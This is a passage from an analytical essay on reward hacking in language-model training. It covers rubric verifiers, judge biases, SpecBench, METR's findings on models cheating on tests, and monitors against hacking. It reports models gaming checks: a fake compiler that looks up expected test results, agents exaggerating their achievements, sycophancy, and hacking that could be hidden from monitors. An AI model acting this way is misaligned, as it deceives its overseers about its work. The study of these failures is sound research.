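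### Early results with human labelers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. To see how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained several policies with different KL penalties. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with ones the posters had written. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. This decline occurred even though labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons, which is high for preference data.

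Optimization on the same task also began to fail at different points under different rewards. Stiennon and colleagues tried best-of-n sampling with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and much lower than with the reward model, even though ROUGE is very easy to compute and always gives the same summary the same score. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences in about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the starting model, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

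*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on requests like those of OpenAI's customers. Labelers, who agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time, preferred its largest version to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. But training with human feedback lowered scores on two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, and translation from French to English. All of these tasks have reference answers, so by the usual measures of verifiability they should have been the safest.

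These losses look more like the result of neglecting some tasks in training than of reward hacking. Open-ended writing made up 46 per cent of the customers' requests, and questions about a supplied text under 3 per cent. When the researchers mixed in some of GPT-3's original training, the losses shrank greatly and labelers liked the model just as much. Factual accuracy improved. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

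*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model, links a similar loss to reward hacking. A reward model for helpfulness had systematic biases, the language model learned to exploit them, and its performance fell on tasks that need complex reasoning. A flaw in the reward for one kind of task can therefore reduce performance on another, and an index measured separately on each category would not detect this effect.

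### Verifier failure in medicine and science

Rubric training extends reinforcement learning to questions without a single right answer. Each prompt comes with a list of weighted criteria, and a language model serves as the verifier, checking which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the weights total 10, an answer that meets two criteria worth 5 and 2 points earns 0.7.

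Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers against the same rubrics. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's is a verifier failure. A rubric failure occurs when judges apply the rubric correctly but the rubric favours worse answers.

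Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | Medicine, weak verifier | Medicine, strong verifier | Science, weak verifier | Science, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
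| Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Exploitation rate | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Final answer length, relative to the start | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Change in overall quality, on a 7-point scale | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The quality ratings in the last row came from judges who didn't see the rubric.

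Within each subject, the verifier that agreed more with the panel allowed less exploitation and did less damage to quality. Between subjects, the weak verifier's agreement with the panel correctly predicted that it would give more undeserved credit in science, but quality fell more in medicine. The strong verifier agreed with the panel equally in both subjects, yet quality fell three times as much in medicine as in science. With only two subjects and one run per condition, this is an exception to the expected order, not evidence for the opposite order.

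The first row measures how well a verifier matches a better panel, which is closer to accuracy than to rater agreement. Agreement among the panel's members is closer to the index a developer would use. Each member matched the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of medical criteria and 96 to 97 per cent of science criteria, so this agreement couldn't have predicted any difference between the subjects. Raw agreement may also exaggerate how much worse the weak verifier was in science. If the panel accepted about 25 per cent of medical criteria and 30 per cent of science criteria, as its scores for the untrained model suggest, the verifier's kappa would be about 0.56 in medicine and 0.50 in science.

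The rise in the exploitation rate may be a better measure of training's effect than its level. Even without any learning, some criteria would gain or lose credit between checks because the model words its answers differently each time, and an unreliable verifier would credit many of them wrongly. That could explain much of the 63 per cent rate at the first check in science. The rate then rose by 12 points in science and 26 in medicine, where quality also fell more, though the rate in science had less room to rise.

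Training with the weak verifier led to overoptimization on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. The paper reports this loss as 25 per cent of the gain, but its scores give 19 per cent. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

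The two verifiers failed in much the same ways, but the weak one failed about seven times as often. In 36 per cent of failures, the verifier gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. In another 35 per cent, it credited something the answer had not stated, and in most of the rest it checked only that the answer was on the right general topic. These proportions barely changed during training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak verifier, showed the same rise in exploitation of about 25 points.

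Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet rubrics it isn't given. It tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and with the weak verifiers it stopped shrinking partway through training. But developers can use it only once training has started, and it can't detect a failure of the rubric itself, because it compares the model against answers written to satisfy that rubric.

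### Rubric failure

Better verification didn't fix the rubrics. The panel compared answers from the strong-verifier medical run with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the panel preferred the trained model 86 per cent of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model 82 per cent of the time without it. (The paper's text gives 85.8 and 78.4 per cent.) Even in the strong-verifier science run, which did the least damage, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons without a rubric.

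The judges also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

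Criteria that reward an answer for including a fact, disclaimer or style carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. If a rubric has ten equal criteria, nine that each ask for a fact and one that forbids false statements, then adding two missing facts and one falsehood to an answer raises its reward by 0.1. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the penalizing criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, yet the judges rated the answers slightly less safe.

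The qualities that got worse in this experiment were mainly ones the rubric barely covered. This fits Wang and Huang's theorem that unevaluated qualities get too little effort, though here they also fell below their starting level. A developer could have seen the imbalance before training by sorting the criteria, but not by measuring agreement about whether an answer meets each criterion, because that agreement doesn't show what the list leaves out.

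### How much of the loss is length

Answers in the strong-verifier medical run grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and length may account for much of the fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions based that rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. An answer with one error in 10 claims would therefore get a 5, while an answer with three in 30 would get a 3, although both have the same error rate. On a given prompt, as the model met more of the criteria for inclusion, it made more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but its error rate didn't rise (−0.01). Three false claims may still be worse for a patient than one, even at the same error rate.

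Length may also explain why the losses were smaller on HealthBench prompts, where answers grew only 1.7 times longer, compared with 2.8 times on the other medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller losses to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5 per cent of their weight on errors and unwanted content. That seems less likely, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the judges in the table didn't see them.

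The judges' instructions also favored short answers, with a separate rating for conciseness and a rule that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. No people compared the answers, and people sometimes prefer longer ones. In the summarization experiments, length explained about a third of the advantage of human feedback over ordinary fine-tuning. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than before.

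However, the reward model in those experiments overvalued length. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time. The growth in length therefore came partly from real preferences and partly from an error in the reward model. Lambert treats wordy, sycophantic or rigid answers as a separate kind of over-optimization, because they can appear without measurable reward hacking.

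### How soon a model finds a judge's bias

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding one known bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each answer against its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and on health questions. They defined the start of hacking as the step where the bonus had clearly made the two scores diverge and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

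| Bias | Instruction following: start of hacking | Instruction following: final score | Health: start of hacking | Health: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 33.3 | – | 47.4 |
| Certain words | Step 116 | 27.3 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings | Not found | – | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 | Not found | – |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

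The final scores come from benchmarks for the same kind of task. On these benchmarks, the untrained model scored 31.7 for instruction following and 42.8 for health.

When the model found the same bias in both categories, the timing depended more on the bias than on the category. Self-praise took hold at most 18 steps apart in the two categories, and the bias toward certain words at most 25, but more than 350 steps separated the two biases. But the model found blessings and the fixed format in only one category each. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the other category for the model to discover them during the run.

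How often each feature appeared in successful versus unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps partly predicted when hacking would begin. Self-praise was much more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model started exploiting it last. The biases it exploited earliest were about equally common in both. Across the six cases of hacking, the rank correlation between this measure (an odds ratio) and the starting step is −0.83. The correlation is strong but comes from only six runs, and for blessings in health tasks, the measurement period ended only eight steps before hacking began.

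Self-praise was the last bias to appear in both categories, but it did the most damage, leaving the model 9.6 points behind its unbiased control in instruction following and 11.3 points behind in health. The other two biases in health left the model behind the control but still slightly better than before training, while all three in instruction following left it worse than before training. A ranking could therefore correctly predict which biases a model will exploit first and still be wrong about which will do the most harm.

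### The April 2025 rollback

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

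OpenAI released the update after its evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company hadn't treated personal advice as a main use of ChatGPT, though many people had begun to rely on it for that. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces an earlier statement by the company, attributes the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

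This case is weak evidence that hard-to-check tasks fail first. It fits the idea, since nobody can quickly verify whether personal advice was good, but OpenAI published no scores by category, no figures for agreement among users, and no comparison with an update that lacked the new reward. It also called its explanation an early assessment. The new reward and the trial with users both counted thumbs-up ratings, so if users tend to approve of flattery, they will raise the reward for it in training and then approve of the result in the trial.

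### Agreement and losses, category by category

Creative writing is the remaining category with a usable agreement figure. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that matched readers' votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs of stories, and its rating of one policy rose and then fell sharply. They trained one policy with a specially trained judge, which agreed with the gold judge on 83 per cent of pairs, and another with an off-the-shelf judge, which agreed on 60 per cent. The policy trained with the specially trained judge reached a higher peak gold rating but ended the run with a lower one, 501 against 542.

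| Category | Reported agreement | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | 73% among labelers | Labelers preferred the trained model |
| Reddit summaries | 77% between labelers and researchers | Better at first, then worse under strong optimization |
| Creative writing | 79% between the gold judge and readers' votes | Gold rating rose, then fell |
| Medical questions | 95–97% within the panel | Quality fell by 0.95 to 2.26 points |
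| Science questions | 96–97% within the panel | Quality fell by 0.31 to 1.65 points |
| Reading comprehension and translation | None, but reference answers exist | Scores fell below GPT-3's |
| Complex reasoning | None | Performance fell |
| Personal advice | None | The model became sycophantic |
| Safety of medical answers | None | Rating almost unchanged |

In this table, higher agreement doesn't go with smaller losses. Labelers agreed least about general requests, where the trained model did well, while the panel agreed almost completely about medical answers that became much worse. But the table can't show that agreement has no predictive value, because the percentages measure different things and include different amounts of chance agreement. By chance, two labelers choosing between two answers would agree 50 per cent of the time, and two judges who each accept a quarter of all criteria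 would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. The losses are also in different units, and the studies applied different amounts of optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns for similar reasons against fitting one law to results from incompatible experiments. Average agreement can also miss errors among the best answers, where training concentrates, and *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy there matters most.

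Differences in training data make the categories harder to compare. InstructGPT was trained on few questions about supplied texts, and the science runs used more than 1.5 times as many prompts as the medical runs. Performance in a category can decline because the model got little training on it, even if the reward was accurate.

A model's starting ability also matters, since a model that can't do a task can earn reward only by cheating. In *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing fast code for graphics processors, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program, so the developers switched to a stronger one. Greater ability doesn't always help, though, as the larger models in the medical experiment showed.

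Some categories may appear safe only because the grader has the same bias that training exploited. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the HealthBench score rose by almost half, from 0.214 to 0.316, but judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers to prompts from the same benchmark 0.24 points worse overall. HealthBench's rubrics put most of their weight on including content, so they reward the habit the model had learned. Wang and colleagues trained a model to praise itself. It scored 9.6 points lower than its control on instruction following but 2 points higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model. They suggest that this judge may be biased toward the same style.

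Benchmarks also affect which declines people notice. Translation has reference answers, so a drop shows up the first time someone runs the test. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy and found out about it after release. Developers may therefore report the losses that are easiest to detect first, even if the hard-to-check categories began to decline earlier.

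## Whether the cost of checking predicts exploitation

The available evidence doesn't show that reward hacking is worse on tasks with a higher checking-cost ratio. Models have exploited some of the checks that take the least effort to run, including a deterministic logic checker. The effort cheating takes relative to honest work seems a more natural predictor, but it can't explain why some models cheat far more than others on the same tasks.

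The hypothesis is that when a trusted check is expensive, developers train on a cheap substitute, and the model exploits the cases where the two disagree. On GDPval, an expert review costs over 100 times as much as a model's answer, so anyone training on that kind of work would use an automated grader for almost every answer. It is less obvious that the substitute will be exploitable, since a cheap grader can be accurate. A task with a cheap trusted check can also have a bad verifier, because developers don't always use the best check they can afford.

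### Larger programs and wider gaps

The most direct support comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents wrote 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, which covered the required features one at a time. Held-out tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might check both in one query. *SpecBench* measures the gap between the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.

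Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but according to the paper's abstract, the gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile of runs, so it describes unusually bad runs. Code size explained only 21 per cent of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks over 25,000.

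Code size is only a rough proxy for the cost of checking. An expert needs longer to review a longer program, but running its tests may take little effort at any length. Longer programs also take longer to write, and if reviewing and writing time both grow in proportion to length, the checking-cost ratio doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues call code size a coarse proxy for how long a task is, since some small programs have difficult interactions and some large ones divide easily into parts.

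The trend may also depend on how many tests the benchmark supplies:

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The largest programs had about as many visible tests as the smallest, so each test had to cover nearly nine times as much code. This fits the hypothesis if developers do a fixed amount of checking regardless of task size. A developer who added tests in proportion to code size might see a much weaker trend.

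Adding visible tests had mixed results, though. When Zhao and colleagues included tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on a C compiler grew by 25 points. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that more tests help when an agent could already do the work but had no signal to do it, and not when the work is too hard.

Much of the gap therefore comes from incomplete work, and deliberate exploits were rare. The clearest exploit was a "compiler" that stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the fake scored higher. No model was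 being trained, so the example shows that selection by a proxy can favour an exploit over a real solution, but does not show how often training would reinforce the exploit.

### Better and worse verifiers for the same task

Comparing verifiers on the same task holds task difficulty constant. Plesner and colleagues replaced the real tests in their Python experiment with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the trained model's score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached when trained on them. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, its score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising.

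That looks like overoptimization, but there was only one run per verifier, and the two curves come from different sets of problems. The larger verifier may not have taken more resources to run, because it activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. It may therefore need less computation per token than the smaller one, though it needs more memory. Running the real tests takes almost no resources, so the task's checking-cost ratio was low throughout. The experiment shows that a worse substitute can do more harm, but it did not test whether high checking costs lead developers to use worse substitutes.

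*LongR* (2026) found less benefit from verifier size in reasoning over long texts, where the verifier was a frozen model that estimated information gain as part of the reward. Increasing the verifier from 1.7 billion to 4 billion parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.6 to 36.2, and increasing it to 32 billion raised the score only to 36.8. When a smaller model was trained, the increase to 4 billion added 0.4 points and the increase to 32 billion added another 0.6, so differences of this size may be noise.

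Web page design provides a better case for putting more resources into the check. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a model with several kinds of judge. The model exploited judges that were given only the code and fixed screenshots by writing longer and longer code to raise its score. Training with a judge that operated each page in a live browser led to better test scores, and the length of the code stayed stable. The browser judge presumably uses more resources per page, but it bases its verdict on how the page behaves, which padding the code doesn't change.

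In mathematics, a verifier that needed more computation was easier to exploit. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared fixed rules with language models as verifiers. More than 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected about 14 per cent of correct answers, often because the format was unfamiliar. The researchers therefore had a 1.5-billion-parameter model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

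With an off-the-shelf model in this role, the trained model's average benchmark score reached 58.3, compared with 55.1 for rules alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the verifier. Among answers the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it recognized rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training iterations, the model being trained began getting meaningless answers accepted. Its reward jumped, its accuracy fell, and training collapsed. Its score had peaked at 58.1 before that, almost as high as with the off-the-shelf verifier, so stopping early would have avoided most of the damage.

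Testing the verifiers with deliberate attacks didn't clearly predict this failure. Fine-tuning made the verifier more vulnerable to several kinds of attack but less vulnerable to gibberish, whose success rate fell from 20.8 to 10.6 per cent. Yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that emerged in training. The most resistant verifier was the smallest, a half-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning. None of the six attacks that the paper highlights fooled it more than 0.4 per cent of the time. A developer who assumed that larger or more elaborate verifiers are safer would have ranked these badly.

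### Exploiting cheap checks

Models can exploit tasks even when a program can score them. The leaky test suites in the earlier audits are one example, and evaluations of released models provide others. These cases suggest that the effort needed to check an answer is not the main cause of exploitation.

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* how often OpenAI's o3 model cheated on two sets of automatically scored tasks. The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

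METR offers three possible reasons for the difference. The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they used different supporting software. Detection methods differed too. On HCAST, another model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. On RE-Bench, people first checked runs with unusually high scores, then read every run in the three task groups where they had found cheating, which would catch more of it.

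This is evidence against using the effort of automatic scoring as an index, because that effort is low on both sets. It's weaker evidence against using the effort of a trusted check. METR points out that telling a clever optimization from a hack often requires specialist knowledge and careful reading of the code. This kind of review may well take longer on RE-Bench. Testing the hypothesis properly would require timing those reviews.

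Later evaluations show that the problem continued and varies between models on the same tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher detected cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted runs that broke the rules as failures, as it normally does, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Other ways of treating those runs gave estimates above 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

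Cheating also seems common on long tasks. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR's assessment of models from February and March 2026 found cheating in at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. That share depends on how often agents succeed honestly. Suppose agents cheat successfully in 5 per cent of runs on every task. If another 80 per cent of runs succeed honestly, cheating accounts for 6 per cent of apparent successes, but if only 25 per cent do, it accounts for 17 per cent. A high share on long tasks could therefore result from their difficulty alone, without agents cheating more often.

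*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested models on logic puzzles that required them to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the answer classified the given trains correctly. Reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the right label for each train instead of giving a rule. Models without that training, including GPT-4.5, didn't.

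The remedy was another automatic check, which also tested each answer on versions of the puzzle with the objects renamed. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of labels doesn't. In controlled training runs, the original check produced the shortcut and the stricter one eliminated it. Both checks are programs that run without a human reviewer, so the effort of checking can't account for the difference. The shortcut did become more common on more complex puzzles, which is another reason to control for difficulty before crediting any index with predicting exploitation.

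Checks that need few resources might even increase exploitation, since they allow more training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reasoning training. Depending on the pair, the later model exploited flawed instructions or scoring 32 to 170 per cent more often. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings, to about four times the original rate, and 43 per cent in the others.

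The researchers suggest that this is because much of the training used coding problems. But only three settings involved coding, and in one the earlier models often couldn't get far enough to cheat. Some of the increase may therefore come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exploit.

### The cost of cheating

The effort an exploit takes, divided by the effort of doing the work honestly, may be a more relevant ratio. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate this ratio in *SWE-Marathon* from 20 large software tasks. They ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. Attempted exploits used between 0.05 and 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same task.

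Suppose an honest attempt takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best agents managed on these tasks. Each honest success then takes 3.3 units on average. An exploit that takes 0.2 units needs less effort per success if it gets past the verifier more than 6 per cent of the time. If it takes 0.05 units, it needs to work only 1.5 per cent of the time. On hard tasks, a verifier would have to catch almost every exploit attempt to make cheating take more effort than honest work.

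But training doesn't usually penalize a model for using more tokens, so in ordinary GRPO a short exploit and a long honest solution earn the same reward. Length still matters indirectly, because a model working under a time or length limit is more likely to finish a short exploit than a long project, and training can reinforce only what the model finishes. The ratio should therefore predict exploitation best when honest work barely fits within the limit.

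The results so far don't show that the cost of checking predicts exploitation well. Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8 per cent of runs and submitted one in 10.2 per cent, or 132 runs. The verifiers caught all 132, although the audit could have missed successful exploits that left no trace. If cheating almost never worked, each success took enormous effort, yet the agents kept trying. This would make sense if they learned to cheat in earlier training, where cheating was rewarded. METR makes the same point about its own evaluations, which give the model no reward and so can only reveal tendencies it already has.

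The ratio also can't explain the differences between models, because GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 per cent on the same 20 tasks. Comparing tasks is a fairer test. In an analysis of failed runs on ten of the tasks, agents cheated in 25 of 61 failures when building a Java language server (a tool that analyses code for text editors) and in none of 61 when matching two networks of proteins. Programs score both tasks. The verifier for the network task computes the quality of the submitted answer directly, while the language server has to reproduce an existing tool's responses, which probably gives agents more to copy or look up. Desai and colleagues report only an overall range for the cost of exploits, so their figures don't show whether exploits were cheaper on the tasks where agents cheated more.

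A developer could estimate this ratio before training by asking one agent to cheat and another to work honestly. Desai and colleagues already used a cheating agent to find and repair weaknesses, and they describe their defences as a way to make obvious shortcuts take at least as much effort as the intended work. The estimate would depend on the cheating agent's ability, since a stronger model might find an exploit that takes less effort. It would also depend on the agent software, which changed the same model's median token use by up to a factor of 12. The exploits in Desai and colleagues' data had all failed, so a working one might take more effort.

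### Whether a fixed reward can last

The Qwen team concludes much more broadly that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the model being trained becomes more capable. If that is right, any index measured once before training will go out of date.

Their main evidence comes from training a model on real software bugs. They had already removed some obvious leaks, such as later versions of the code that contained the fix. The model still found information it wasn't supposed to use, and attempts that retrieved parts of an existing solution passed the tests 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall. They then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and penalized suspicious behaviour. A reviewing agent regularly looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list.

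| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, with no detected hacking | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, with detected hacking | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tests in total, so a developer looking only at the pass rate would have chosen it. Late in training, its rate of passing without detected hacking fell sharply, even though its overall pass rate could stay high.

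These results are strong evidence that one fixed reward failed, but the benefit of the monitor is harder to judge. The same kind of monitoring supplied both the penalty in training and the measure of success, so a model that had learned to hide its hacking would also appear in the first row. METR warns that penalizing detected cheating can teach models to hide it. An independent review of the runs that passed without detection would help show whether the monitor reduced hacking.

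The universal claim is also stronger than the evidence supports. The Qwen team cites Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a verifier doesn't need to decide every case. It can require a formal proof with each program and reject whatever it can't confirm, which means rejecting some correct programs but never accepting one that violates the specification. The specification might still omit something the user wanted, though this is rarely a problem when the task is exact, as in adding decimal numbers.

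Greater ability does not always lead to more exploitation, either. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests, because they more often built programs whose parts worked together. The claim is more convincing as a warning about verifiers that cover only part of what people want. Fixed verifiers can also become less useful without any hacking. Huang and colleagues found that their rule-based verifiers wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to match.

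A checking-cost ratio calculated from a single answer leaves out the work of maintaining the monitor. The Qwen team had to keep sampling the model's work throughout training, looking for new tricks and updating the monitor. Two tasks with the same ratio could need very different amounts of this maintenance, depending on how many ways there are to cheat.

### Hacking and plain weakness

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects with easily verified progress, even ones that take experts days or weeks, but did much worse when the work needed strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. This pattern fits Wei's law, and it could arise without any exploitation.

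The two explanations predict different scores. A merely weak model should do badly on both the proxy and the trusted check, while a hacking model should do well on the proxy but badly on the trusted check. A developer who has only the trusted score may not be able to tell them apart.

Some behaviour falls between weakness and reward hacking. According to the URIBurner summary, METR found that on tasks where agents couldn't easily measure their progress, the agents made serious errors, justified doing an easier version of the task and exaggerated their achievements. An exaggerated report is a sign of weakness if nobody believes it, but it becomes reward hacking if a grader accepts it during training. METR tested finished models, so its evaluation can't show whether a grader had rewarded such reports.

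Whether a model knows it is going against the user's intention also helps distinguish exploitation from honest failure. When METR asked o3 whether one of its hacking plans fitted what the user wanted, it answered no in all ten trials, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the task. By contrast, a database that handles each feature on its own but fails when a query combines them may be an honest attempt that fell short, even though it passes all the visible tests.

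In SWE-Marathon, agents failed more often through weakness than through cheating. Of 526 failures that Desai and colleagues attributed to the agents, 42 per cent came from code that didn't work, 31 per cent came from running out of time, and 15 per cent involved reward hacking. They counted any run with a sign of cheating as reward hacking, so some of those agents might have failed anyway.

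## Delayed outcomes in recommender systems and language-model training

A long wait for the true outcome mainly slows learning. More lasting losses come from optimizing a quick signal that represents the outcome badly, which can happen even without a delay. Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, which choose the products, posts or podcasts each user sees. Their developers were optimizing clicks in place of slower outcomes long before anyone trained a chatbot on human ratings.

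### Predicting a slow outcome from a quick signal

Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, describe an online shop that wants to recommend ebooks its customers will finish within 90 days. If the shop waited 90 days to learn about each new book, it would miss many sales. Instead, it can predict how far customers will read in the first day, then use that to predict whether they will finish. New data improve the first prediction every day. The second needs data on finishing, which arrive slowly, but the shop can pool them across all its older books.

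Suppose past customers who read a third of a book on the first day finished it 60 per cent of the time, and other customers finished it 10 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of a new book's buyers read a third on the first day, the predicted finishing rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30 per cent.

Statisticians call the quick signal a surrogate. The method is valid if the action affects the outcome only through the signal. For the shop, this means that once it knows whether a customer read a third of the book, knowing which book it was would not help predict whether the customer finishes it. The relationship between the signal and the outcome must also be the same as in the older data.

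Suppose the shop's algorithm starts to favour books with gripping openings and dull endings. The share of buyers who read a third on the first day rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so the predicted finishing rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent. But only 30 per cent of the buyers who read a third on the first day now finish, and the true rate falls to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 22 per cent. First-day reading was a good predictor of finishing in the old data because nobody was yet choosing books for their openings.

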